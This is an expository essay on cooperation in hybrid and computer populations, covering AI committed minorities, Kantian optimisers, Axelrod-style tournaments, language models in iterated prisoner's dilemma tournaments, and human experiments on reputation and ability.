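Software is well suited to act as a committed minority because its designers can fix its behaviour. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compared two kinds of AI agent in a human population playing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate, while "discriminatory" agents recognise whether a person is about to cooperate and cooperate only if so.

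Suppose there are 100 people, and cooperating costs a player 1 and gives its partner 2. People copy each other or a Samaritan, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence them. The formulas of Booker and colleagues give the number of AI agents needed before people spend more time in universal cooperation than in universal defection:

| Influence of payoffs (β) | Samaritan agents | Discriminatory agents |
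|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 102 |
| 2 | about 230 | 102 |
| 10 | over 800,000 | 102 |

Samaritans encourage cooperation only by example. They help defectors as much as cooperators, so defecting still earns 1 point more, and people who pay attention to payoffs will notice. Discriminatory agents make cooperation more profitable, which works at any β, but the model assumes that nobody copies these agents. Raising the benefit from 2 to 4 lowers the number of discriminatory agents from 102 to 35 and leaves the number of Samaritans almost unchanged. The figures assume that discriminatory agents recognise intentions perfectly, so mimics can't fool them.

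Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, found a similar contrast in the ultimatum game. Their model has 100 human proposers, who offer either half or a tenth of a sum, and 100 human receivers, some of whom refuse the smaller offer. AI proposers that always offered half did little to promote fairness under strong selection. AI receivers that refused unfair offers were far more effective, because a refusal makes an unfair offer unprofitable. One such receiver was enough under weak selection, but around 58 were needed under very strong selection.

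The second figure looks too low. With 58 strict AI receivers and 100 people who accept anything, an unfair offer earns 0.9 × 100/158 = 0.57 on average, while a fair one earns 0.5. By that calculation, fair offers earn more than unfair ones only when there are more than 80 AI receivers.

Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that predicted the lowest offer each receiver would accept and offered half only to those who would refuse less. These outperformed both fixed types, and fewer of them were needed under strong selection. They give people a reason to hold out for a fair offer, which unconditional generosity does not.

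*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) models households whose software agents schedule appliances under prices that rise with demand. Agents that coordinated through a public signal could reduce congestion even when only some households had them. The structure of the game did not penalise these early adopters, although households without the agents gained more under some conditions.

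### Complements and substitutes

The team and the kitchen respond to a committed minority in opposite ways because each agent's choice affects the others' incentives differently in the two cases. Actions are strategic complements if others doing more gives an agent a reason to do more too, as in the team, and strategic substitutes if it gives the agent a reason to do less, as in the kitchen.

Suppose each agent in a large population picks a number. Sophisticated agents correctly predict the average and choose their best reply to it. Without naive agents, everyone picks 10. Now let 10% of the population be naive and pick 20 regardless:

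| | Sophisticated agents' best reply | What they pick | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | 2 + 0.8 × average | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| **Substitutes** | 18 − 0.8 × average | 9.5 | 10.6 |

If the sophisticated agents had stayed at 10, the average would have been 11. When actions are complements, the sophisticated agents move in the same direction as the naive agents and more than triple the naive agents' effect on the average. When actions are substitutes, they move in the opposite direction and cancel almost half of that effect. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) showed that naive agents have a disproportionate effect in models of the whole economy when actions are complements.

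In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr argue that a selfish minority can lead to a non-cooperative outcome if its behaviour gives the majority an incentive to copy it, and that a minority who care about others can likewise lead to a cooperative one.

In *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Potters and Suetens (2009) tested whether cooperation depends on how a player's best reply changes with the partner's choice. They had 110 students play 30 paid rounds in fixed pairs, with both players choosing a number from 0 to 28 in each round. In some versions of the game, a player's best reply rose by 0.3 when the partner's number rose by 1, and in others it fell by 0.3. The equilibrium, the best joint outcome and the gain from defecting were the same in every version.

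On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation, pairs averaged 0.45 with complements and 0.20 with substitutes. Eleven pairs in each condition reached stable full cooperation, which took 7 rounds on average with complements and 14 with substitutes. The remaining pairs averaged 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes. Potters and Suetens attribute the difference to mixed pairs, in which a cooperator plays against a best-responder. The best-responder partly follows the cooperator if actions are complements and undercuts the cooperator if they are substitutes. Two cooperators do equally well in both games once both are cooperating, so the type of game matters most when the players differ.

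The same logic can make it profitable to be naive. In *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020), firms choose how sophisticated their data analysis will be, and each firm's choice is a best reply to the others'. The firms end up underestimating how strongly customers react to prices, so they charge too much. With complements, they all earn more than in the ordinary equilibrium, and with substitutes they earn less.

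### Kantians among best-responders

The economist John Roemer proposed the Kantian optimiser, an agent that is neither naive nor a best-responder. It is named after Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The agent considers what would happen if everyone scaled their action up or down by the same factor, and it is satisfied when no such change would make it better off. A best-responder considers only changes to its own action, so two Kantians can reach outcomes that two best-responders miss.

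*Moral Geometry* (2026) gives the conditions for equilibrium when one Kantian meets one best-responder. They can be applied to the market from earlier, where the price is 12 minus total output, and to a market where each firm sets a price and sells 10 minus its own price plus half its rival's. The third game in the table is a public good, in which each player gets twice the total contribution minus half the square of its own. Each entry is what the first-named player earns:

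| Game | Kantian with Kantian | Kantian with best-responder | Best-responder with Kantian | Best-responder with best-responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting quantities** | 18 | 0 | 36 | 16 |
| **Setting prices** | 50 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| **Public good** | 8 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 6 |

The best-responder earns more in all three games, whichever type it meets, so Kantians die out if pairs form at random. How much a Kantian loses depends on the game. Prices are complements, so the best-responder partly follows the Kantian's higher price, and the Kantian earns only 1.6 less than each of two best-responders would. Quantities are substitutes, so the best-responder expands as the Kantian cuts back to bring total output down to 6, and they reach equilibrium only when the Kantian produces nothing.

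Kantians can survive when they meet each other more often than they would by chance (assortment). In the public-good game, a few Kantians can invade a population of best-responders if their chance of meeting another Kantian is above 28%.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, found another way to protect Kantians. They analysed public-good games like this one, where a best-responder always contributes the same amount, here 2. Their Kantian applies the scaling test only to contributions above that amount. A best-responder contributes nothing extra, and scaling zero gives zero, so the test never assumes that the best-responder will contribute more. The Kantian then does best by contributing 2 as well, and both get 6. Two Kantians still contribute 4 each and get 8 each.

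Kantians now never earn less than best-responders and earn more whenever they meet each other, so they can invade from any starting share. Sloev and Lianos stress that their Kantians use the same test with every partner, whereas those in Curry and Roemer (2012) and Grafton, Kompas and Van Long (2017) switch methods when they face a best-responder.

In practice, this Kantian behaves like a conditional cooperator and has the same weakness. The result assumes that players can see each other's type. A best-responder mistaken for a Kantian would contribute 2 while its partner contributed 4, and would get 10. The result also assumes that two Kantians will choose the better of their two equilibria, since contributing 2 each also passes the test.

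## Computer tournaments

The populations discussed so far contained a few types, all chosen by the modeler. In a computer tournament, many people submit programs that they hope will win, and every program plays every other. This tests elaborate programs against opponents that nobody picked to suit them, but the results still depend heavily on which programs are entered.

### Why tit-for-tat won

Axelrod recruited mainly game theory experts for his first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). Tit-for-tat was the simplest of the 14 programs they submitted. The top eight places went to the eight programs that were "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect, except in some cases in the last few rounds.

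When nice programs played each other, they all averaged about 599 points, almost the 600 that 200 rounds of mutual cooperation bring. The differences between them came from the other opponents. These averages per encounter come from the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint:

| Program by | Place | Against nice programs | Against Graaskamp's | Against Downing's | Against the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
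| **Anatol Rapoport (tit-for-tat)** | 1 | 599 | 597 | 597 | 317 |
| **Tideman and Chieruzzi** | 2 | 599 | 310 | 601 | 361 |
| **Nydegger** | 3 | 599 | 433 | 158 | 381 |
| **Friedman** | 7 | 599 | 307 | 207 | 360 |

Against the last five opponents, tit-for-tat did worse than any other nice program. It won the tournament because it was the only one to reach steady cooperation with both Graaskamp's program and Downing's. As always, it only tied with them, 597 to 597.

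Downing's program, a sophisticated agent, estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate in response to cooperation and in response to defection, then chose the moves with the best long-run result. But it began by assuming that its partner would ignore its moves, so it defected in the first two rounds. Friedman's program never cooperates again after a single defection, so the two scored about 200 points each. Tit-for-tat retaliated only briefly. Each side scored 6 points over the first three rounds, and 197 rounds of mutual cooperation then brought both totals to 597.

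Downing's program came tenth. According to Axelrod, it would have won easily if it had started by assuming that opponents respond to how it treats them. Its method of learning was good, but its initial assumption led unforgiving opponents to stop cooperating before it had learned anything.

A different format would probably have produced a different winner. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs, including the random one, into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but won only 11% of these contests, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. The finalists were nearly always nice, so tit-for-tat's ability to get difficult partners to cooperate no longer helped it.

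### The second contest and its reruns

Axelrod (1980) describes the second contest in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Its 62 entrants could learn from the results of the first, and they no longer knew how long a match would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first contest but came 24th in the second, where some entries looked for opponents that were slow to retaliate.

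In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving code of these programs to rerun the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so the original contest could have had a different winner by chance. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place, possibly because of a bug that Knight and colleagues corrected.

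Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent looks random or very uncooperative, and if so it switches to defecting. These additions helped little in a field where programs cooperated 75% of the time. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell to 65%, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat.

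In 2012, Stewart and Plotkin ran a smaller tournament to see how zero-determinant strategies, including extortionate ones, would do. A generous one called ZD-GTFT-2 won, according to Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Knight and colleagues later added all the strategies from that tournament to Axelrod's second field:

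| Place | Program | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ZD-GTFT-2 | 2.834 |
| 2 | Borufsen's program | 2.825 |
| 3 | Generous tit-for-tat (forgives about a third of defections) | 2.819 |
| 4 | Tit-for-tat | 2.812 |

The other zero-determinant strategies were spread across the ranking. In a much more varied field of 272 programs, Borufsen's placed 16th, the highest of any entry from Axelrod's second contest. Tit-for-tat's record is therefore due in large part to opponents who had read about its first victory and wrote programs that would cooperate with it.

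### Entries that worked as a team

A 2004 contest allowed people to submit several programs each. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes how a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise each other and colluded to raise one member's score. The team's programs took the top three places.

Programs in these tournaments see only each other's moves, so they can recognize each other only by playing an agreed sequence of moves. One program can then keep cooperating while the other defects and collects 5 points per round.

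If 57 of the 60 programs gave up points to the other three in this way, in a field of 223, each of the three would get about 5 points per round from 57 of its 222 opponents. It would then need an average of only 2.3 against the rest to reach 3 overall, the score for mutual cooperation with every opponent in every round.

This scheme works because a contest ranks programs individually. A favourite and a feeder together score 5 points in each round, while two cooperators score 6. If successful types spread, the feeders would tend to die out because they score nothing against the favourites, and the favourites would then lose their advantage.

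A handshake also works only if other programs in the tournament recognize it. In a tournament of 176 strategies run by Harper and colleagues, two handshake programs were among the five with the most match wins, but neither was in the top 15 by score.

### Programs trained to win

Harper and colleagues also used machine learning to produce strategies. They started with general designs, such as lookup tables and small neural networks, and repeatedly adjusted them to raise their scores against more than 170 strategies. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top 11 places, and tit-for-tat never won.

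The best programs cooperated with strong opponents and never defected first, but they retaliated quickly and exploited weak opponents. They outscored fairly few of their opponents. Among them, the one with the most wins beat at most 60 of its 175 opponents, while an unconditional defector beat about 162.

The trained programs had an advantage here because they had practised against many of the same opponents. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology tested how well such results carry over by drawing 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 strategies. Each field played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one with random match lengths, and one with both. Trained programs took ten of the top 15 places in the standard tournaments, but their opponents there also came from the collection used in training. In Glynatsi and Knight's earlier version of the analysis, tit-for-tat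 typically finished about a third of the way down the standard rankings.

No program was best under all four conditions. A program called DBS, which models its opponent and allows for mistakes, won at least half of its tournaments with up to 10% noise, but it didn't make the top 15 when match lengths were random. The best program overall was a machine with 16 internal states, trained with 5% noise. It typically finished in the top 5% under every condition, which suggests that training with mistakes also prepares a program for unfamiliar situations.

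The researchers then looked for traits that went with success:

- In standard tournaments, programs that cooperated more tended to finish higher. With noise, they tended to finish lower.
- Programs that cooperated after mutual defection tended to do worse under every condition.
- Forgiving a partner's defection was more useful with noise than in short matches.
- Most winners cooperated about as often as the average program in their tournament, except when there was both noise and a random ending.
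- Winners were somewhat extortionate, but pure extortioners did badly because they couldn't return to mutual cooperation with strong opponents.

Axelrod advised players not to envy a partner's score or be too clever. The researchers instead recommend being "a little envious" and consider cleverness acceptable.

These traits are only correlated with success, and together they account for about half of the variation in how programs finished. Matching the average level of cooperation may also result from responding well, and not be a separate skill. Tit-for-tat cooperates almost exactly as often as its partners do, without any information about the field as a whole.

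### What longer memory adds

Press and Dyson proved that, for any strategy with a longer memory, some strategy that remembers only the last round scores at least as well against an opponent who also remembers only the last round. Longer memory can still help in a tournament, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that it is useless. The best one-round strategy differs from opponent to opponent, and a program doesn't know in advance whom it will meet, but a longer memory can help it find out during play.

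The results of Harper and colleagues give an idea of how much this is worth:

| What the trained program remembers | Average per round |
|---|---|
| Both players' last move | 2.901 |
| The same, plus the opponent's first move | 2.912 |
| Both players' last two moves, plus the opponent's first two | 2.955 |

The agent with the longest memory here scores less than 2% more than the one with the shortest. Remembering the opponent's first moves probably helps because they remain a clue to its type for the rest of the match.

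The Max Planck researchers also found that memory had only a small direct effect. With other traits held equal, a program that used the history of the whole match typically finished about one percentage point higher in the ranking than one that used none of it. This may understate the value of memory, since a program may need it to have some of those other traits, such as cooperating with strong opponents but not with weak ones.

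Memory is more valuable when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. In an endless match, even very rare mistakes lower their average score from 3 to 2.25 per round, because they spend equal time in each of the four possible outcomes. Two win-stay-lose-shift players return to cooperation within two rounds, but a player who always defects can exploit that strategy every other round.

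*Friendly rivals* avoid both problems. They return to cooperation with their own kind after mistakes, and no opponent can outscore them in the long run. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes a supercomputer search which found that a tiny fraction of the strategies that remember three rounds are friendly rivals. One of them, CAPRI, is simple enough to describe in words, and it displaced other strategies in evolutionary simulations under various conditions.

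### Inferring what a partner values

All these programs are written or trained for a single game. Tit-for-tat has nothing to copy in a game where "cooperate" and "defect" aren't labelled or the payoffs keep changing. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent for such games, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It tries to infer what others value, and it gives weight to the welfare of those who seem to value others in the same way as it does.

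Let R₁ be the agent's own payoff, R₂ its partner's, and p the probability it gives to the partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$R_1 + p\,R_2$$

Suppose two agents take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. A Reciprocator gives if 3p is more than 1, or p is above 1/3, where p is the probability it assigns to the other agent also being a Reciprocator. It starts with p at 1/2 and divides the remaining probability equally between selfish agents, who never give, and altruists, who always do.

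If the partner moves first and gives nothing, the agent concludes that the partner is probably selfish. Assuming 2.5% of actions are mistakes, p falls to about 5% and the agent stops giving. But if the partner gives nothing just after the agent gave nothing, p rises to about 66%, because a Reciprocator would also have refused then, while an altruist would have given. The same action can therefore raise or lower the agent's trust, depending on what the partner had reason to believe.

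Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put these reciprocators in populations of ten that also included selfish agents and altruists. Every decision was new, with different payoffs and numbers of options. Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair had at least three interactions. With nine interactions, they stayed ahead of selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

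They could also cooperate when each pair met only once, if enough of them observed the others' actions. This cooperation was more fragile, and selfish agents took over when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of actions.

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, extortioners and other fixed rules, and was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation broke down without it when mistakes exceeded 10%, but its presence let cooperation survive two to three times as many mistakes. A Reciprocator that already trusts its partner treats an isolated defection as a probable mistake, whereas generous tit-for-tat forgives every partner at the same rate.

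The Reciprocator also counters the naive cooperators who let defectors into a tit-for-tat population. Once it is sure that its partner is an altruist, it stops valuing the partner's payoff and exploits the partner. Becoming sure takes a while, because altruists and Reciprocators behave alike at first.

These results depend on the generous assumption that the agent starts with a list of types it might meet that includes every type in the simulation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, and that a cheat would reveal itself within a few defections. But when payoffs vary, a mimic could cooperate while the stakes are low and defect when they are high. The researchers didn't test such a type.

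### Language models among the classic programs

A language model can also adapt to a game from a description of it. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments in which such models competed, mostly against ten classic programs. Six had a population of 24 agents, starting with two copies of each type. Over five phases, types with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost them. The models were given the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round.

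Five of the tournaments varied the models and this chance of ending:

| Models | Chance of ending per round | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated | Gemini copies in phase 5 | OpenAI copies in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
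| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, matches average only 1.3 rounds, which is too short for cooperation to be worthwhile, even with tit-for-tat. Gemini cooperated less under this condition. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more than before and was extinct by the third phase.

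Gemini had exploited the cooperative types until they were gone. The only other survivor, with eight copies, was suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner. These two types earned little more than 1 point per round from each other. Gemini's success in this tournament did not require much reasoning, since an unconditional defector would have done about as well, but none of the classic programs was one. In longer matches the same model mostly cooperated, which shows that it could adapt.

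The most successful type in long matches was a program that identifies which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply. It outperformed the language models, growing from two copies to seven when the newer models played with a 10% chance of the match ending.

In a sixth tournament, which kept adding a random player, Gemini grew from two copies to three while OpenAI's model stayed at two. The seventh started with four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, the inference program and a random player. All three models cooperated in more than 90% of moves. By the last phase, Gemini had six copies, Claude five and OpenAI's model three.

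Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and small differences in score often disappeared when they rounded the number of copies. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no type gained or lost a copy. The difference at 75% is too large to be a rounding effect, but differences of one or two copies mean little. All the models they tested are well behind those of late 2026.

Two other studies give a mixed picture of how well language models adapt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports that models did as well as the best of 240 classic strategies, and sometimes better. When an opponent changed strategy mid-match, the models responded within a few rounds. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* describes tournaments with 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Most of them kept cooperating even when matches were short, and only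 GPT-5-mini adapted well to match length.

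## Experiments with people

People, too, usually keep cooperating until close to the known end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Concern for reputation can explain this even if they are all selfish, as long as they suspect that some of the others are not.

### A small doubt about the partner

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) considers two selfish, far-sighted players, Row and Column. Column thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, and Row knows that Column thinks this.

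Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row plays tit-for-tat and a 90% chance that Row is selfish. If Column cooperates until Row defects, and then defects for the rest of the game, Column earns 300 points against tit-for-tat and at least 99 against a selfish Row, for an average of at least 119. Column must average at least this much in any equilibrium.

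If a selfish Row defects first, Column learns that Row is selfish, and both defect from then on. Row then gets at most 5 + 99 = 104. If Row plays tit-for-tat instead, it never ends up more than 5 points behind Column. Kreps and colleagues show that Column would do at least as well against tit-for-tat as in equilibrium, so Row gets at least 114. A selfish Row therefore starts by imitating tit-for-tat.

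If q is the size of Column's doubt, their formula implies that with these payoffs Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/q + 2 rounds remain. That is 62 rounds for a doubt of 10% and 602 for a doubt of 1%. This number doesn't depend on the length of the game, so the longer the game, the smaller the share of rounds in which defection can occur. The real limit is lower than the formula gives. In one of their examples, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Column is certain of facing tit-for-tat, when defection should occur only in the last round.

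Even if Column knows that Row is selfish, Row still imitates tit-for-tat and Column pretends to be fooled, as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. If the players instead suspect only that their partner might enjoy mutual cooperation, both must have this suspicion for cooperation to be possible, and even then it isn't guaranteed.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by varying whether people could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be altruistic. People responded much as the theory predicts. But if people play many such games and find that most partners defect near the end, they may stop believing that their opponent could be altruistic, and defect earlier and earlier. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe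 the evidence on whether this happens as inconclusive after more than half a century of experiments.

### Four hundred games in a month

Most experiments last an hour or two, which may be too short for cooperation to unravel. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues had people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new random, anonymous partner for each game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 5 and mutual defection paid each 3. If only one player defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, and they earned $107 on average.

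For about a week, people began defecting earlier and earlier in the game, as backward induction would suggest, but then this shift stopped. Over the whole experiment, people cooperated in more than 84% of their decisions.

Mao and colleagues found two groups of players. Fifty-eight people came to cooperate until some late round and then defect regardless of what their partner did. The other 36 (38%) were "resilient cooperators", who almost never defected first but stopped cooperating for the rest of a game once their partner defected. The resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the other group on every day after the first.

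The payoffs show why a minority like this can stop the unravelling. Consider a player who now defects from round 9 and thinks of starting in round 8. The change gains 2 points against partners who start in round 8 or 9, but loses 2 against partners who would have cooperated for longer. Earlier defection therefore stops paying once enough partners cooperate for longer. If 40% of players are resilient cooperators, the rest have no reason to change their behaviour in this mixture:

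| Player's first defection | Share of players | Average points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never defects first | 40% | 46.2 |
| Round 10 | 10% | 47.2 |
| Round 9 | 30% | 47.2 |
| Round 8 | 20% | 47.2 |

By this calculation, resilience loses a player 1 point per game, or about 2%. If everyone always defected, they would all get 30.

Mao and colleagues simulated the same situation with 100 agents. Some were resilient cooperators, and the others learned from their past opponents and chose the strategy with the highest expected payoff. With 40% resilient cooperators, the learners most often started defecting in round 9, though many started in round 8 or 10, and cooperation stayed stable for at least 4,000 games. Without any resilient cooperators, the learners were defecting from the first round within 400 games.

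The tipping point in the simulation was at about 10% resilient cooperators. Below that, the learners ended up defecting from the start. The same figure follows from the payoffs. Suppose all the learners always defect, and one of them switches to cooperating until the last round with any partner who does the same. It gains 18 points whenever it meets a resilient cooperator (52 instead of 34) and loses 2 whenever it meets a defector (28 instead of 30), so switching is worthwhile only if more than one partner in ten is a resilient cooperator.

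The experiment did not vary the share of resilient cooperators, so the tipping point remains a prediction. Participants played in two groups of about 50, so each pair probably met around eight times without knowing it. They could have guessed that they would meet the same people again, which may have made them more cooperative.

The experiment also doesn't show why some people were resilient. In a survey at the end, some mentioned their partner's welfare, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. Some thought cooperation was in their own interest over such a long experiment, and some gave no reason beyond the rule itself. Patience, kindness and habit can therefore lead to the same moves. A single day's play would also have been misleading, because many people who at first looked like resilient cooperators gave up after partners repeatedly defected on them in the final rounds.

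### Groups with different test scores

A more direct way to study ability is to measure it before people play. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave British students a test of reasoning about visual patterns, then split them at the median score without telling them the basis for the split. Within each group, students played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. Each player earned 48 if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing.

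High and low scorers began with similar rates of cooperation. Over the session, the rate rose to between 80% and 90% among high scorers but stayed at about 40% among low scorers. Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. If the partner then stops cooperating, defecting gains 2 points immediately but loses 23 in every later round. At any point, a game has three more rounds to go on average, so the expected loss is 69 points.

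High scorers were not simply more generous, since both groups cooperated little when the chance of another round was only 50%, apart from one session of high scorers. With these payoffs, players who cooperate until their partner defects must make up at least 16% of a group to earn more than unconditional defectors in the longer games, and at least 38% in the shorter ones.

The groups also did about equally well in a repeated stag hunt, where nobody can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation. This suggests that low scorers had trouble with resisting an immediate gain, not with following a strategy in general. Their moves alone can't show whether they forgot their plan, ignored the later rounds or cared less about them.

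Ability may have the opposite effect in games with a known end. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij of the centipede game, where the pot grows until someone takes it. People who were better at backward induction played closer to the theoretical prediction that players take the pot immediately. In the open-ended games that Proto and colleagues used, looking further ahead gives players a reason to cooperate.

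### Who gains from mixing

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) later ran an experiment in Germany, reported in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, that compared 108 people in separate groups with 106 in mixed ones. They used the same payoffs and the same 75% chance of continuing.

In the first 20 games, low scorers grouped together cooperated 22 percentage points less often than people in mixed groups and earned 5.6 fewer points per round. High scorers grouped together cooperated 10 percentage points more often than people in mixed groups and earned 2.5 more points per round. Since the two separate groups were equally large, people in mixed groups earned on average about 1.5 points more per round than people in separate groups. In later games, the low scorers' disadvantage remained, but the high scorers' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

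Mixing thus helped low scorers more than it hurt high scorers. Proto and colleagues estimated which of four simple strategies best fitted each person's moves in blocks of five games, and how often the person departed from it:

| | Choices that departed from the strategy | Blocks that fitted constant defection best |
|---|---|---|
| **Low scorers, separate** | 7.1% | 29% |
| **Low scorers, mixed** | 4.2% | 13% |
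| **High scorers, mixed** | 3.3% | 8% |
| **High scorers, separate** | 2.8% | 6% |

In mixed groups, low scorers met more partners who cooperated steadily, and they learned to cooperate faster. After a partner defected on them, high scorers were less likely to cooperate in mixed groups than they were among other high scorers.

Proto and colleagues explain this with models of evolution and learning in which people sometimes fail to carry out their strategy. Such mistakes set off retaliation and lower what two conditional cooperators can earn together. A constant defector has nothing to keep track of, so defection becomes relatively more attractive as errors increase. People may therefore forgive error-prone partners less, even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone.

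The error rates depend on the assumption that everyone follows one of the four strategies. A single deliberate defection to test the partner's reaction would look like a mistake. High scorers may have made fewer mistakes or experimented less. In either case, their main advantage was steady play rather than an ability to predict a partner.

People in these experiments didn't know each other's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers were less trusting of lower-scoring partners. Knowing a partner's score can therefore undo part of the benefit of mixing high and low scorers.

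### Cooperators, free-riders and reciprocators

Other experimenters have sorted people by how they respond to others' contributions. Houser and Kurzban (2003), in *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, had 84 students play in groups of four. Each player divided 50 tokens between a private account and a common pool, which paid every member half a token for each token in it. Players then took turns seeing the total and changing their contributions until the game ended at a random point. Group members changed between games.

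For each player, Houser and Kurzban fitted a line relating the player's contributions to the others' average contribution. They called the player a free-rider if the line stayed below half the tokens, a cooperator if it stayed above half, and a conditional cooperator, or reciprocator, if it rose from below half to above it. They admit that the halfway mark is arbitrary. People behaved fairly consistently from game to game, and groups with more cooperative members sustained higher contributions.

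The Economist's *Games people play* (2005) reports on the 2005 version of this research by Kurzban and Houser. Of the 84 participants, 13% were cooperators, 20% free-riders and 63% reciprocators. Kurzban and Houser then formed groups of known types and predicted fairly reliably how much the groups would contribute. The three types earned the same on average.

This is surprising, because contributing all 50 tokens returns only 25 to the contributor. A free-rider in the same group gets an equal share of the pool and keeps all 50 tokens, so always finishes 50 tokens ahead of a full cooperator. For the two to earn the same on average, the cooperator's three partners must contribute 50 more tokens in total than the free-rider's partners do, or about 17 more each. Reciprocators can create this difference because they give more when others give more. If nobody responded to others' contributions,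 free-riders would earn more.

If evolution had balanced the three types, they would be expected to earn the same amount, and The Economist interprets the result this way while calling it preliminary. But the reported percentages imply only about 11 cooperators and 17 free-riders, too few to rule out modest differences in earnings. A stable balance also requires each type to do worse as it becomes more common, which can't be tested with a single mixture. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a group's mix of types affects its cooperation than that evolution maintains this particular mix.

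### People against learning algorithms

None of these experiments isolates the ability to plan for a partner's reactions. *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) came closer by having people play against computers that followed simple learning rules. More than 600 people took part. Most played over the internet for a place on a public list of high scores, while others played for money in a laboratory. They knew they were facing a computer, but not which rule it followed.

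For 40 rounds, each person chose the output of one firm in a two-firm market like the one described earlier. The main possible outcomes in each round were:

| | Person's profit | Computer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each makes 36 units (equilibrium)** | 1,296 | 1,296 | 2,592 |
| **Person makes 54, computer 27** | 1,458 | 729 | 2,187 |
| **Each makes 27 (cooperation)** | 1,458 | 1,458 | 2,916 |
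| **Each makes 54** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One computer program chose the best reply to the person's last output. Another replied to the person's whole history of outputs, and a third favoured outputs that had earned it high profits before. A fourth kept moving its output in the same direction while its profit rose, and reversed direction when its profit fell. The last copied the output of whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. All the programs included some randomness so that people couldn't easily guess their rules.

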